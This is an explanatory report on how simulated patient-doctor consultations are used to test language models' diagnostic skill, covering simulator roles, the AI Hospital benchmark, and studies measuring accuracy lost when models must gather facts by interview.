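# Simulated patient-doctor conversations for testing and improving diagnosis by language models

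## What is a simulated diagnostic consultation?

A simulated diagnostic consultation is an exercise in which a language model (the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots) plays a doctor and interviews a second program that plays the patient. The second program answers from a case record that the first has no access to. The interview ends when the first program names a disease, and a grader compares that answer with the diagnosis in the record. Researchers run these exercises to test whether a model can reach a diagnosis by asking questions, which is a different skill from recognising a disease in a finished description.

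In an invented case, a written summary describes a 45-year-old man with two days of sharp chest pain that worsens when he lies flat and eases when he leans forward. He had a cold the week before, and his electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) has changes in nearly every lead. A capable model given this summary will very likely answer pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. If the same model instead receives only the words "45-year-old with chest pain", a heart attack, a clot in the lung, acid reflux, a strained muscle and pericarditis are all still possible, and nothing favours pericarditis. The model has to ask whether posture changes the pain and think to order the ECG.

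### Exam questions and consultations

Most tests of medical language models give the model a written summary of a patient, often with answer options, and ask for a single reply. According to *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026), such tests have shown that models hold substantial clinical knowledge and can approach or exceed physicians on written examinations. But someone has already done much of a doctor's work by taking the history, choosing the tests and deciding which absent symptoms to mention. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high score on such a case measures how well a model reasons from evidence that other people selected.

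In a consultation, the clinician has to select the information needed for a diagnosis. The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle in which the clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps if the explanation is still inadequate. The information comes from the interview, the physical examination, tests and referrals to other clinicians, in no fixed order.

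From one round to the next, the clinician usually maintains a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could still explain the findings, ideally with a probability for each. The five candidates for the chest pain above are an example. If the man says that leaning forward helps, pericarditis moves up the list and the others move down. The clinician must also judge when to stop. The National Academies point out that clinicians can begin treatment before they are certain, once they have reduced their uncertainty enough to choose the next step in care well.

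### Standardised patients and the OSCE

Medical schools faced a similar problem with human students. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, recalls that clinical examinations around 1970 mostly tested physical examination and neglected history-taking, and that a candidate's result depended partly on luck.

Part of the remedy was the standardised patient, a trained person who plays the same case for every examinee. The review *Standardized Patients in Medical Education* credits the American physician Howard Barrows with introducing the method in 1963, under the name "programmed patients". Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice*, date it to the 1950s and also credit Paula Stillman. According to Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017), in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators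 (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, standardised patients in high-stakes examinations learn to behave in a highly repeatable way so that each candidate gets an equal chance. In ordinary teaching they may respond more freely.

The objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, made more use of them than any other examination. *Set up and run an objective structured clinical exam*, a practical guide in the BMJ, describes it as a circuit of stations. At each station, an examiner assesses a practical skill against a marking scheme fixed in advance. Gleeson, who coined the name, dates the first full OSCE to June 1977 in Dundee, where more than 100 final-year students took it in one morning.

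Tests of language models use the same kind of script, repeatable behaviour and marking scheme written in advance, but a second model plays the patient instead of a person. The main reason is that the human version is labour-intensive. Faculty must write the cases, people must play them and experts must score them, so Fajardo and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such tests, consider the human version suitable for an occasional audit but too slow for developers who change a system every week. Their own simulator produced 7,097 conversations with 366 invented patients.

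An OSCE can mark communication, professionalism and management as well as diagnosis, but many simulators score only the final diagnosis. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) followed the OSCE more closely in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*. They converted 1,638 published teaching cases into simulations and kept the teachers' marking criteria, about 15 per case. In a stroke case, one criterion is whether the model started clot-dissolving treatment within the permitted time.

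In medical education, a "simulated patient" is a person. Lewis and colleagues note that many people use the term interchangeably with "standardised patient", while *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients*, a German position paper, reserves "standardised" for examinations and "simulated" for teaching. Writers on language models use "simulated patient" for software. In this report, a simulated patient is always a language model and a standardised patient is always a person.

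### The four roles

A simulation splits the consultation among four roles, and each role holds only part of the case.

| Role | What it holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor model | The opening complaint and whatever it has learned so far | Asks questions, orders tests, gives the diagnosis |
| Simulated patient | A script of what the patient could plausibly report | Answers the doctor model's questions |
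| Test-results agent | Findings from examinations, laboratory tests and scans | Returns a finding on request |
| Grader | The reference diagnosis or a list of marking criteria | Scores the doctor model |

The doctor model is the one being tested. The other three roles are part of the test setup and should behave the same way for every doctor model.

A simulated patient with the complete record might reveal the diagnosis or mention a laboratory value no patient would know. Liang and colleagues therefore divide each teaching case into four packets, one for each role, and automatically check whether facts have leaked from one packet into another. Twelve clinicians also reviewed 100 of the finished cases, partly to look for such leaks.

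Papers use different names for these roles, and "Examiner" is the most confusing. In Ravenda and colleagues' paper, the Examiner is the grader, and an agent named Data returns the test results. In AI Hospital, a simulator from 2024, the Examiner returns the test results and a Chief Physician does the grading. Liang and colleagues use an "environment controller" to return test results and handle procedures and changes in the patient's condition, and an "evaluator" to do the scoring. From here on, this report uses the names in the table.

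A simulated consultation has four roles, but only the doctor model diagnoses. This differs from a decision team, in which several models discuss a case and return one joint answer.

### From opening complaint to graded diagnosis

Ravenda and colleagues give the encounter a compact general form. A case is a set of four items:

c = (x₀, S, R, d*)

Here x₀ is the opening complaint, a single sentence with the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. S is the patient script, R is the registry of test results, and d* is the reference diagnosis, which the real patient's doctors finally reached. The doctor model is given x₀ but not S, R or d*.

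Their cases are 1,000 reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* about real patients. For each report, a separate model writes the script S. The script covers symptoms and their timing, past illnesses, medicines, allergies and family history, but leaves out test results and the diagnosis. The registry R holds every documented examination and test in its original form, such as an image for a chest X-ray or a table for a blood panel. The researchers dropped cases in which the patient could not speak on arrival, because a relative would have had to answer instead.

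At each turn the doctor model looks back over everything said and found so far and takes one of three actions:

- **Ask.** It puts a question in its own words to the simulated patient, which answers from S.
- **Test.** It requests a physical examination, laboratory test or scan. If the item is in R, the test-results agent returns it. If the original doctors never did that test, the agent reports it as unavailable.
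- **Diagnose.** It commits to a disease, and the encounter ends.

In the chest-pain case, the doctor model might first ask what the pain feels like and be told it is "sharp". It might then ask what makes the pain better or worse, and be told that it worsens when the patient lies flat and eases when the patient leans forward. The model then requests an ECG, receives the tracing, and answers "pericarditis". If it had asked only about smoking and family history, the patient's answers would have been true but of little use, and would not have revealed how posture affects the pain.

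The test depends on a patient who volunteers nothing. Ravenda and colleagues instruct their simulated patient to answer briefly, in lay language, and to reveal only what the question covers. If the patient recited half the script after "tell me what's wrong", the doctor model would have nearly the whole case, and the test would reward models that ask little. This restriction makes the conversation somewhat less realistic, since many real patients offer more than the doctor asked for. The test-results agent works under a similar restriction. It reports only documented findings, so a sensible test can return no result because nobody ordered it in the original case.

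The encounter has a limit of 50 turns, after which the doctor model must give a diagnosis. The limit keeps a model from succeeding by ordering every test. The grader then marks the diagnosis correct, partially correct or incorrect. A partially correct answer identifies the right kind of disease or mechanism but is less precise than the reference diagnosis. For example, "pericarditis" would probably be marked partially correct if the reference were tuberculous pericarditis. In their main results, Ravenda and colleagues count partially correct answers as successes, reasoning that such an answer would still send a patient to the right specialist. Other researchers may count these answers differently, so accuracy figures from different simulators are not directly comparable.

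The consultation described so far is the interactive setting, in which the doctor model starts with little information and must ask for the rest. In the static setting, the doctor model receives x₀, S and R together in one prompt and answers at once. The same grader scores both. The gathering loss is static accuracy minus interactive accuracy on the same cases. Because the static prompt contains exactly what a perfect interviewer could have learned, Ravenda and colleagues treat static accuracy as an upper bound on what a model can achieve by asking. The bound is generous because the full record includes test results that may point straight to the disease, and a doctor starts a consultation without those results.

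### Premature closure and anchoring

When facts arrive one at a time, a diagnostician can make errors that a complete written case tends to hide. Two such errors are premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence, and anchoring, which means clinging to a first impression when later evidence contradicts it. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, lists both among the most common biases in diagnosis. The Merck Manuals' *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* gives the example of a woman with a long history of migraine who arrives with a severe headache. Her doctor assumes it is another migraine and misses a new bleed around the brain.

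The concern comes from human medicine, where diagnostic errors are well documented. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, an analysis of 100 cases, found premature closure to be the most common cause. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it directly in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a striking but misleading detail. Without the detail, the students' mean accuracy score was 0.27 out of 1. With the detail near the beginning, it fell to 0.11, and the students read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. When such a detail came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17 and reading speed did not change significantly.

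Faster reading would be expected if the students had already made up their minds, but it does not prove that they had. Al Essa and colleagues concede that the students may have read on only to confirm their first idea, and the instructions had told them to work quickly and trust first impressions.

*Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, found that anchoring was associated with premature closure and with delay in reaching the right diagnosis. It also presents realistic simulation as better than written notes for detecting such errors, because notes provide all the information at the start.

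Both errors are visible in the transcript of a simulated consultation. A doctor model that answers "heart attack" after two questions, without ordering an ECG, has closed too early. One that is told that leaning forward brings relief, but keeps asking only about cholesterol and smoking, has anchored. Ravenda and colleagues stress that in either case the missing fact was in the record, and the simulation would have returned it if the model had asked.

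### Testing, training and teaching

Medical schools also use language models as simulated patients, so that students can practise taking a history. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lebai Lutfi, 2026) reviews 39 studies of such systems, typically with 10 to 50 students each. In these systems a human asks the questions, and the designers care about whether the conversation feels real and whether the student finds the system usable. This research provides little evidence about how well a model diagnoses, and it is outside the scope of this report.

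To test models, developers have each one play the doctor and keep everything else fixed, so that differences in score reflect differences between the models. They can also use these consultations to train the doctor model, by turning each full transcript and verdict into a signal that makes useful questions more likely. Ravenda and colleagues propose rewarding each question or medical test for the diagnostic information it provides, whereas most current training rewards only a correct final answer to a problem that was complete from the start.

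## How does AI Hospital work, and what did it show?

AI Hospital is an early simulator of diagnostic consultations that researchers at Alibaba and two Chinese universities built from real medical records. Fan, Tang and colleagues first described it in *AI Hospital* in February 2024 and last revised the paper that June. The models they tested as doctors, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest. The design and the error analysis are still useful because they show where a consultation can fail even when the record contains every fact needed for the diagnosis.

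### How the simulator divides a record

Fan and colleagues split a finished medical record into what the patient said, what the tests found and what the doctors concluded, and distribute this information among the agents.

The simulated patient receives the subjective part of the record, which contains symptoms, their apparent cause, past illnesses and habits. The test-results agent receives the objective part, which contains test reports such as blood counts and chest X-rays. The grader receives both parts and the diagnostic part, which gives the final diagnosis, the reasons for it and the course of treatment. The doctor model receives none of the record.

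GPT-3.5 plays the patient and the test-results agent, and GPT-4 is the grader. Before each consultation, GPT-4 also invents a background and personality for the patient and writes the opening complaint. The patient is instructed to give short, truthful answers in everyday language, but need not mention everything relevant. Medical students checked a sample of conversations and found that 98.1% to 99.7% of the patient's answers agreed with the record, though answers can agree with the record without being realistic.

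### How a consultation proceeds

Three agents share one conversation, so each message begins with a marker that names its recipient. The doctor model requests a test by telling the simulated patient to have it. The patient passes the request to the test-results agent and then repeats the result to the doctor model.

The test-results agent first checks whether a request names a specific examination. If it does, the agent looks up that examination in the objective part of the record and reports the finding. If not, it returns no results. Fan and colleagues tried 50 vague requests, such as one for the most recent examination details, and the agent rejected all of them.

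If the record contains no such examination, the agent reports no abnormalities. Ravenda and colleagues' simulator instead reports a missing test as unavailable, which is safer because a normal result counts as evidence against a disease. AI Hospital can therefore lead a doctor model to wrongly discount a disease because of a test that nobody performed.

In one of the paper's cases, GPT-4 missed a patient's gallstones because it never recommended an abdominal ultrasound. Fan and colleagues give few other details, so the symptoms here are only an illustration. Suppose the patient has pain under the right ribs after fatty meals. The simulated patient opens by complaining of stomach pain, and the doctor model asks where it hurts and when. If the doctor model then recommends an ultrasound, the patient requests it, the test-results agent finds the report, and the doctor model sees that it shows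 gallstones. Otherwise, the doctor model never gets the report, however well the patient describes the pain.

The consultation ends when the doctor model gives a diagnosis with its reasons and a treatment plan. The simulated patient then adds an end marker to its reply. If the doctor model never reaches a diagnosis, the simulator stops the conversation after a preset number of rounds.

The doctor model's brief instructions tell it to avoid diagnosing on too little information, ask repeated questions, request tests when necessary and name a specific disease. Fan and colleagues kept the instructions simple because more complex ones led some models to write the patient's lines as well as their own. The models that diagnosed too early in the results below therefore did so against an explicit instruction.

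### The MVME benchmark

Fan and colleagues used the simulator to build a benchmark, the Multi-View Medical Evaluation (MVME). They collected Chinese records from a medical website, and physicians helped them remove those with missing information or other faults. Of the 506 that remained, 180 came from surgery, 153 from internal medicine and 94 from obstetrics and gynaecology. The other 79 came from paediatrics; ear, nose and throat medicine; and smaller departments.

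Hospital doctors then checked five records from each of ten departments. They accepted a record only if its diagnosis, reasoning and treatment were all fundamentally correct, and 47 of the 50 (94%) passed. Because the sample was small, the true share of sound records could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Some doctor models may therefore have lost marks for disagreeing with a faulty record.

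After each consultation, the doctor model writes a report in five parts: symptoms, examinations, diagnosis, the reasons for the diagnosis, and treatment. The grader compares each part with the record and scores it from 1 to 4. A diagnosis scores 4 if it agrees completely with the record and 1 if it is entirely wrong.

Fan and colleagues convert the marks to a scale from 0 to 100. Their lowest published average is 13.97, so a mark of 1 must convert to 13.97 or less, probably 0. If the conversion is evenly spaced, an average of 30 for diagnosis means an average mark of about 1.9, slightly below the level that the grader's instructions describe as partial agreement. It does not mean that 30% of the diagnoses were correct.

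A wrong diagnosis can also lower the scores for reasons and treatment. According to the original Chinese grading instructions, if the diagnosis is wrong, the other two parts must agree poorly with the record.

MVME has a separate disease-overlap score that does not depend on the grader's marks. It extracts the diseases named in the report and in the record, and links both lists to ICD-10, the World Health Organization's standard classification of diseases. If M is the set of diseases in the model's report and T is the set in the record, then:

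precision = |M ∩ T| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ T| / |T|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's diagnoses that are in the record, and recall is the share of the diseases in the record that the model named. Suppose a record lists gallstones, diabetes and high blood pressure, and the model names gallstones and gastritis. Its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.4.

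### How the models scored in 2024

The table gives the main results, all on a scale from 0 to 100. A "doctor" in the team rows is a doctor model.

| Arrangement | Symptoms | Examinations | Diagnosis | Disease-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, interactive | 66.39 | 31.03 | 23.90 | 25.37 |
| Wenxin-4.0, interactive | 67.79 | 30.43 | 26.23 | 25.91 |
| Qwen-Max, interactive | 61.69 | 26.60 | 26.46 | 29.56 |
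| GPT-4, interactive | 69.03 | 25.10 | 29.36 | 30.26 |
| Two doctors, no dispute resolution | 75.49 | 43.03 | 35.56 | 33.74 |
| Two doctors, dispute resolution | 78.06 | 47.10 | 38.06 | 35.21 |
| Three doctors, dispute resolution | 80.26 | 49.63 | 39.60 | 38.00 |
| GPT-4, static | given | given | 58.89 | 46.88 |

GPT-4 had the best diagnosis score of any single model in the interactive setting, at 29.36. It scored 58.89 in the static setting, so its gathering loss was 29.53 points. These points are average marks, not percentages of correct diagnoses. Fan and colleagues ran the static test only with GPT-4, so their results don't give a gathering loss for the other models of 2024 or for current ones.

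Even with the complete record, GPT-4 fell 41.11 points short of full marks, so poor information gathering does not explain the whole shortfall. Weak medical reasoning probably explains some of the remaining gap, and errors in the records or strict grading may also contribute.

The loss also looks smaller on the disease-overlap score, F1. GPT-4's interactive F1 was about 65% of its static F1, but its interactive diagnosis mark was only half its static mark. Most of the fall in F1 came from recall, which dropped from 38.90 to 21.64, while precision fell less, from 58.97 to 50.26. After an interview, GPT-4 mainly left out diseases it would have named with the full record.

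It was much better at collecting symptoms than at choosing tests, scoring 69.03 for symptoms and 25.10 for examinations. A sample of 50 GPT-4 consultations is consistent with this. Fan and colleagues' reviewers assessed 378 exchanges with the simulated patient in that sample and only 61 with the test-results agent, just over one per consultation.

Fan and colleagues fitted straight lines to the models' scores and found that models that collected more complete information about symptoms and examinations also tended to diagnose better. This correlation comes from a handful of systems, and a stronger model may be better at both tasks for other reasons. Among the single models, GPT-4 was an exception, because it diagnosed better than GPT-3.5 even though GPT-3.5 had the highest examination score and GPT-4 had one of the lowest.

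### Why GPT-4 missed diagnoses

The grader gave GPT-4 the lowest mark for diagnosis in 219 of the 506 cases, or 43%. Fan and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and assigned each to one type of error.

In 99 cases, including the one with the missed gallstones, GPT-4 omitted a necessary test. In another 52, it diagnosed a complication but missed the disease behind it. For example, it diagnosed soft-tissue swelling in a patient's feet but overlooked the diabetes. In the remaining 68, GPT-4 had the symptoms and test results it needed but still reached the wrong conclusion.

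Omitted tests account for 45% of the failures, more than any other type. Many of the complication errors may also be failures to gather information, since Fan and colleagues attribute them partly to GPT-4 not asking about the patient's wider health. But GPT-4 would probably still have made the 68 errors of judgement, 31% of the total, even if it had interviewed perfectly.

Cases do not always fit one category. A model that settles on the wrong disease early may not order the test that would reveal the right one, so an omitted test can result from an earlier error of judgement. The review also leaves out partly wrong diagnoses, those with a mark of 2, which may have failed for different reasons.

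### The dispute-resolution procedure

Fan and colleagues also tried to improve the diagnosis by combining several doctor models into a decision team. Each model first interviews the same simulated patient separately. Since the models ask different questions, they come back with different findings and often different diagnoses. A coordinating agent then leads them through a discussion:

1. The coordinator collects the symptoms and test results from every interview. Where the accounts conflict, it checks with the simulated patient and the test-results agent, and then writes a shared summary of the facts.
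2. It compares the diagnostic reports and lists up to three points of disagreement, with the most important first.
3. Each doctor model reads the list and the other models' reports. It can adopt a better argument or keep its own view, and it submits a new report.
4. The coordinator looks for remaining disagreements. If it finds any, it makes a new list and the doctor models discuss again, up to a maximum number of rounds. Otherwise it writes the final report.

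The paper calls this coordinator "Chief Physician", like the grader, but the coordinator begins with none of the record.

The two-doctor team consisted of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the three-doctor team added Wenxin-4.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. GPT-4 alone had scored 29.36 for diagnosis. The two-doctor team scored 35.56 without dispute resolution and 38.06 with it, and the three-doctor team scored 39.60. The three-doctor team therefore gained 10.24 points over GPT-4 alone, compared with 6.20 for the two-doctor team without dispute resolution.

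Dispute resolution itself added only 2.50 points. Fan and colleagues give an uncertainty of about 2.8 points for each of the two scores, so the gain is weak evidence that dispute resolution improves diagnosis. The evidence that it speeds up agreement is clearer, since more discussions reached consensus within four rounds. Faster agreement reduces computation, but the models can still agree on a wrong answer.

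The team's larger advantage may come from interviewing the patient more than once. GPT-4 scored 25.10 on examinations and the two-doctor team scored 43.03, even without dispute resolution. With three doctors, the score reached 49.63. A second interview can produce an ultrasound result that nobody requested in the first, which discussion alone cannot do. Dispute resolution might also have added evidence, because the coordinator can go back to the patient and the test-results agent to settle a conflict.

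To separate these effects, one could give a single model the pooled findings from all the interviews and see whether the team still diagnosed better. Fan and colleagues did not report this comparison. Their version without dispute resolution still involved rounds of discussion, so it does not isolate the effect of pooling either.

The teams also named more diseases. GPT-4 alone named 1.52 per case, and the three-doctor team named 3.20. Recall rose from 21.64 to 36.54, but precision fell from 50.26 to 39.58. For every two cases, the team named about one additional disease that was in the record and more than two additional diseases that were not. F1 still improved, from 30.26 to 38.00, but it does not measure the extra tests or unnecessary treatments that a longer list could mean for a real patient.

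### Limits of the records and the scoring

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that records in one language may not represent other health systems, that 506 cases may not cover rare diseases or the full complexity of practice, and that conversations between agents may not reproduce conversations between people. The treatment score compares the model's plan with only the one treatment course in the record, so a reasonable alternative that many doctors would accept could still get a low mark.

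Another possible problem is hindsight. Doctors often write or revise a patient's history after they know the diagnosis, and they may then emphasise the symptoms that fit it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measured how much this could matter, using emergency admissions from an American hospital database. Four language models chose the correct diagnostic category in 25.4% of cases when they read information recorded at or before arrival, and in 39.7% when they read a summary of the kind that benchmarks use. Removing the names of diseases did not shrink the gap.

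The arrival records lacked the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. They did not test AI Hospital, but its simulated patients also answer from completed records, so their descriptions may help diagnosis more than a real patient's would on arrival. In the audit, the easier text raised the scores of six interactive systems but barely changed their ranking. If MVME behaves similarly, its comparisons between models are more reliable than its absolute scores.

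### Later tests on the same cases

At least two groups have rerun the MVME cases with newer models. In *MEDCO*, Wei, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used 247 of them to test a system for medical education and kept the other 259 as practice material. On the original scale from 1 to 4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet working alone averaged 2.247 for diagnosis, while AI Hospital's team of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 2.227 on the same cases. A single newer model had roughly matched the older pair within months. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the grader, and may have favoured its own reports. The older pair still scored higher on disease overlap, with an F1 of 39.41 against 31.25.

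Before Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked further questions, Wei and colleagues also let it consult advice it had stored from the practice cases. Its mark for choosing examinations rose from 2.113 to 3.138, but its diagnosis mark rose only from 2.247 to 2.453.

In *Empowering Medical Multi-Agents with Clinical Consultation Flow for Dynamic Diagnosis*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reran all 506 cases with GPT-4o as the grader instead of the older GPT-4. For diagnosis, GPT-4 scored 31.56 and Qwen-Max 32.87. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, scored 36.56, only 5 points more than GPT-4.

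Changing the structure of the consultation made a larger difference. Wang and colleagues divided it into questioning, examination and diagnosis, and gave the doctor model a list of suitable actions for each phase. The model could return to an earlier phase if it needed more information. With this structure, Qwen-Max's diagnosis score rose from 32.87 to 49.80, and its examination score from 35.24 to 63.31. Consultations, which had typically lasted four or five turns, now most often lasted eight.

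When Wang and colleagues applied their method to only one phase at a time, applying it to the diagnosis phase improved results only slightly. This fits the error analysis from AI Hospital, in which omitted tests were the most common failure. One model with a better interview procedure also improved by more than the original three-doctor team had, which weakens the case that a team of models is necessary. This comparison is only approximate, because the two gains were measured with different graders and starting models.

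Wang and colleagues' results do not show how close Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 came to their own limits, because the paper reports no static score for either of these newer models. The upper bound it gives, 58.89, matches GPT-4's score in the original static test.

No published rerun of MVME appears to include a model from 2026. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMR*, cite AI Hospital but test their own team of models on written examination questions. Researchers who test newer models in consultations now use other simulators. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and *TeleMedBench* (2026) has 996 online consultations and also scores the care plan, communication and use of software tools. Their cases and marking differ from MVME's, so their scores cannot be used to measure how far current models have improved on GPT-4's 29.36.

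## How much accuracy do models lose when they must gather the facts themselves?

Seven language models lost between 24.8 and 36.5 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy when they had to interview a simulated patient instead of reading the complete case. Ravenda and colleagues measured this loss in November 2026 on the 1,000 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases described earlier. Each interview could last up to 50 turns.

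The scores below are percentages of cases, and they count partially correct diagnoses as successes.

| Doctor model | Static | Interactive | Gathering loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 24.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 29.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 34.3 |
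| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 34.2 |

The ranking also changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was the best model when it could read the whole case, but it came third when it had to conduct the interview. GLM 5.3 Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, moved from second to first, seven points ahead of Luna. A hospital that chose between these two on written cases alone would have picked the weaker interviewer.

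A loss in points can understate how badly a weak model did. Gemma 3 lost fewer points than GPT-6 Luna, but it started from a lower static score and lost more than half of it. Llama 4 Scout and Ministral 8B also lost more than half of their static accuracy. GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept about two thirds of theirs.

The scores are much lower if only fully correct diagnoses count. In the interactive setting, GLM 5.3 Flash drops from 54.4% to 36.6% and GPT-6 Luna from 47.4% to 27.6%, while the three weakest models all fall below 8%. The four strongest models keep the same ranking. About a third of the diagnoses counted as successes for GLM 5.3 Flash are only partially correct, compared with 67% to 76% for the three weakest models.

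Earlier studies had found a similar drop with older models. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) introduced CRAFT-MD, a test that compares how models perform on exam-style questions and in simulated conversations. According to Harvard Medical School, all four models in the study did well on the questions and worse in conversation. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the same method to neurosurgery board questions and also found a drop, as AI Hospital had for GPT-4 in 2024.

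### The transcript-transfer experiment

A model can fail in an interview because it never obtains the decisive finding, or because it obtains the finding and misreads it. To separate these two failures, Ravenda and colleagues had every model diagnose from the same interviews, those of GLM 5.3 Flash:

1. They took GLM's transcript of each case and removed its final diagnosis. The transcript still contained the opening sentence, GLM's questions and test requests, the patient's answers and the test results. It also contained GLM's written readings of any images, but not its hidden reasoning.
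2. They loaded the transcript into another model's context with GLM's questions marked as that model's own, so the model continued as if it had conducted the interview itself.
3. They told the model to end the encounter and give a diagnosis, which the usual grader then marked.

All six other models improved. The last two columns of this table follow from the published scores.

| Doctor model | Own interview | GLM's interview | Share of gathering loss recovered | Points still below static |
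|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.6 | 48.0 | 71% | 9.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 21.9 | 45.9 | 70% | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.7 | 44.9 | 65% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 38.5 | 52.2 | 38% | 22.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.4 | 56.3 | 24% | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3 | 54.1 | 15% | 21.0 |

Llama 4 Scout doubled its accuracy without any change to the model. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4, so most of their difference in the interactive setting came from how they conducted the interview. GPT-6 Luna scored slightly higher on GLM's interviews than GLM did, though the difference was not statistically significant. It evidently interprets interviews as well as GLM does, and it came third because of the questions and tests it chose.

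The experiment holds the evidence constant, but some of Llama's 24.4-point gain may come from GLM's reasoning in the transcripts. A small model that cannot interpret a chest scan receives GLM's interpretation. GLM's questions also indicate which diagnoses it was testing for. For example, a run of questions about travel and insect bites points towards an infection, whatever the patient answers.

Every model also stayed well below its static score. Ravenda and colleagues infer that even the best interviewer left important evidence uncollected, which is likely, since GLM had to stop after 50 turns and the static prompt contains everything. But models may also find a transcript harder to use than the static prompt, even when the facts are the same. The static prompt is an orderly record, while a transcript can run to dozens of turns and include questions that revealed nothing useful. Testing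 the models on a short written summary of GLM's findings would show how much the format matters.

*DiagTrace* (2026) separates gathering from diagnosis in the opposite way. It gives the doctor model the correct diagnosis at the start and tests whether the model can recover the supporting findings within a fixed number of turns. Diagnostic errors therefore cannot affect the score. The task is easier than a consultation in one respect, because a doctor who already knows the disease knows which findings to look for.

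### Recognising a useful fact and asking for it

GPT-5.5, a larger OpenAI model from April 2026, has the same difficulty. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tested the model on 181 cases it could solve when given all the information, so a lack of medical knowledge cannot explain its failures.

In one condition, GPT-5.5 requested facts one at a time. In the other, it read the completed case without the diagnosis and ranked the facts it rated most useful. A fresh copy of the model then diagnosed from only the top-ranked facts. Accuracy was 33.1% after three requests, compared with 73.5% from the top three facts. After twelve requests, it was 52.5%, compared with 77.3% from the top twelve facts.

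Wasted requests explain part of the difference. Only 58.7% of GPT-5.5's requests produced a new fact, while 25.3% repeated something it already knew and 16.0% matched nothing in the case, so three requests yielded about two facts. To account for this, Ling cut the ranked list to the number of facts GPT-5.5 had obtained in each case. Accuracy was still 63.0% with the ranked facts, against 33.1% with the facts GPT-5.5 had gathered itself. Most of the gap therefore came from which facts the model had. In 64.6% of cases, six requests were not enough to obtain the fact it would later rank first.

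Ling also replaced free-form questions with a fixed menu of possible requests, with the results hidden. On 120 cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% both with and without the menu, so clumsy wording of questions is not the main reason models lose accuracy.

The comparison sets a standard that no interviewer could meet. A model that has read the whole case can rank a positive biopsy first because it has already seen the result. A doctor has to order the biopsy to learn the result, and may also order several tests that come back normal. Ling therefore treats the ranked facts as an upper reference and does not propose them as a method for real consultations.

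### Longer interviews

Asking more questions did not reliably produce better diagnoses in Ravenda and colleagues' test. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 both used nearly all 50 turns, but their scores differed by almost 22 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout both stopped after about 20 to 25 turns, and their scores differed by 15 points.

For most of the models, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than those that ended in a right one, typically by one to a few turns and about one test. Difficult cases are likely to lead to both longer interviews and wrong diagnoses, so these differences do not necessarily show that the extra questions did harm. GLM 5.3 Flash, the most accurate interviewer, requested markedly more tests than any other model, so some models may well have ordered too few.

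Accuracy also varied by specialty. Averaged over the seven models, it was lowest in lung medicine, at 26.9%, and highest in obstetrics and gynaecology, at 58.0%, though the second figure comes from only 17 cases. Ravenda and colleagues suggest that lung cases are hard because the decisive evidence is often in scans, breathing tests or exposures at work, none of which is obvious from the opening complaint. In obstetrics, the patient's sex and pregnancy already narrow the possibilities. However, these scores come from simulated conversations, and lung cases could also be harder to diagnose from a full record.

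### How far the size of the loss depends on the test

The loss of 25 to 37 points applies to unusual cases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes cases for their teaching value, so many involve rare diseases or misleading symptoms. The loss could be smaller in an ordinary clinic, where more patients have common diseases with typical symptoms and a few obvious questions may be enough.

Some of the static scores may also be too high, because the cases were published between 1992 and June 2026 and models may have been trained on some of them. A model is more likely to recognise a published case from its full record than from one sentence about the patient. Ravenda and colleagues note this risk and suggest comparing older cases with newer ones. If models do remember the cases, part of the accuracy they lose when they must gather the facts comes from having less chance to recognise the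 case.

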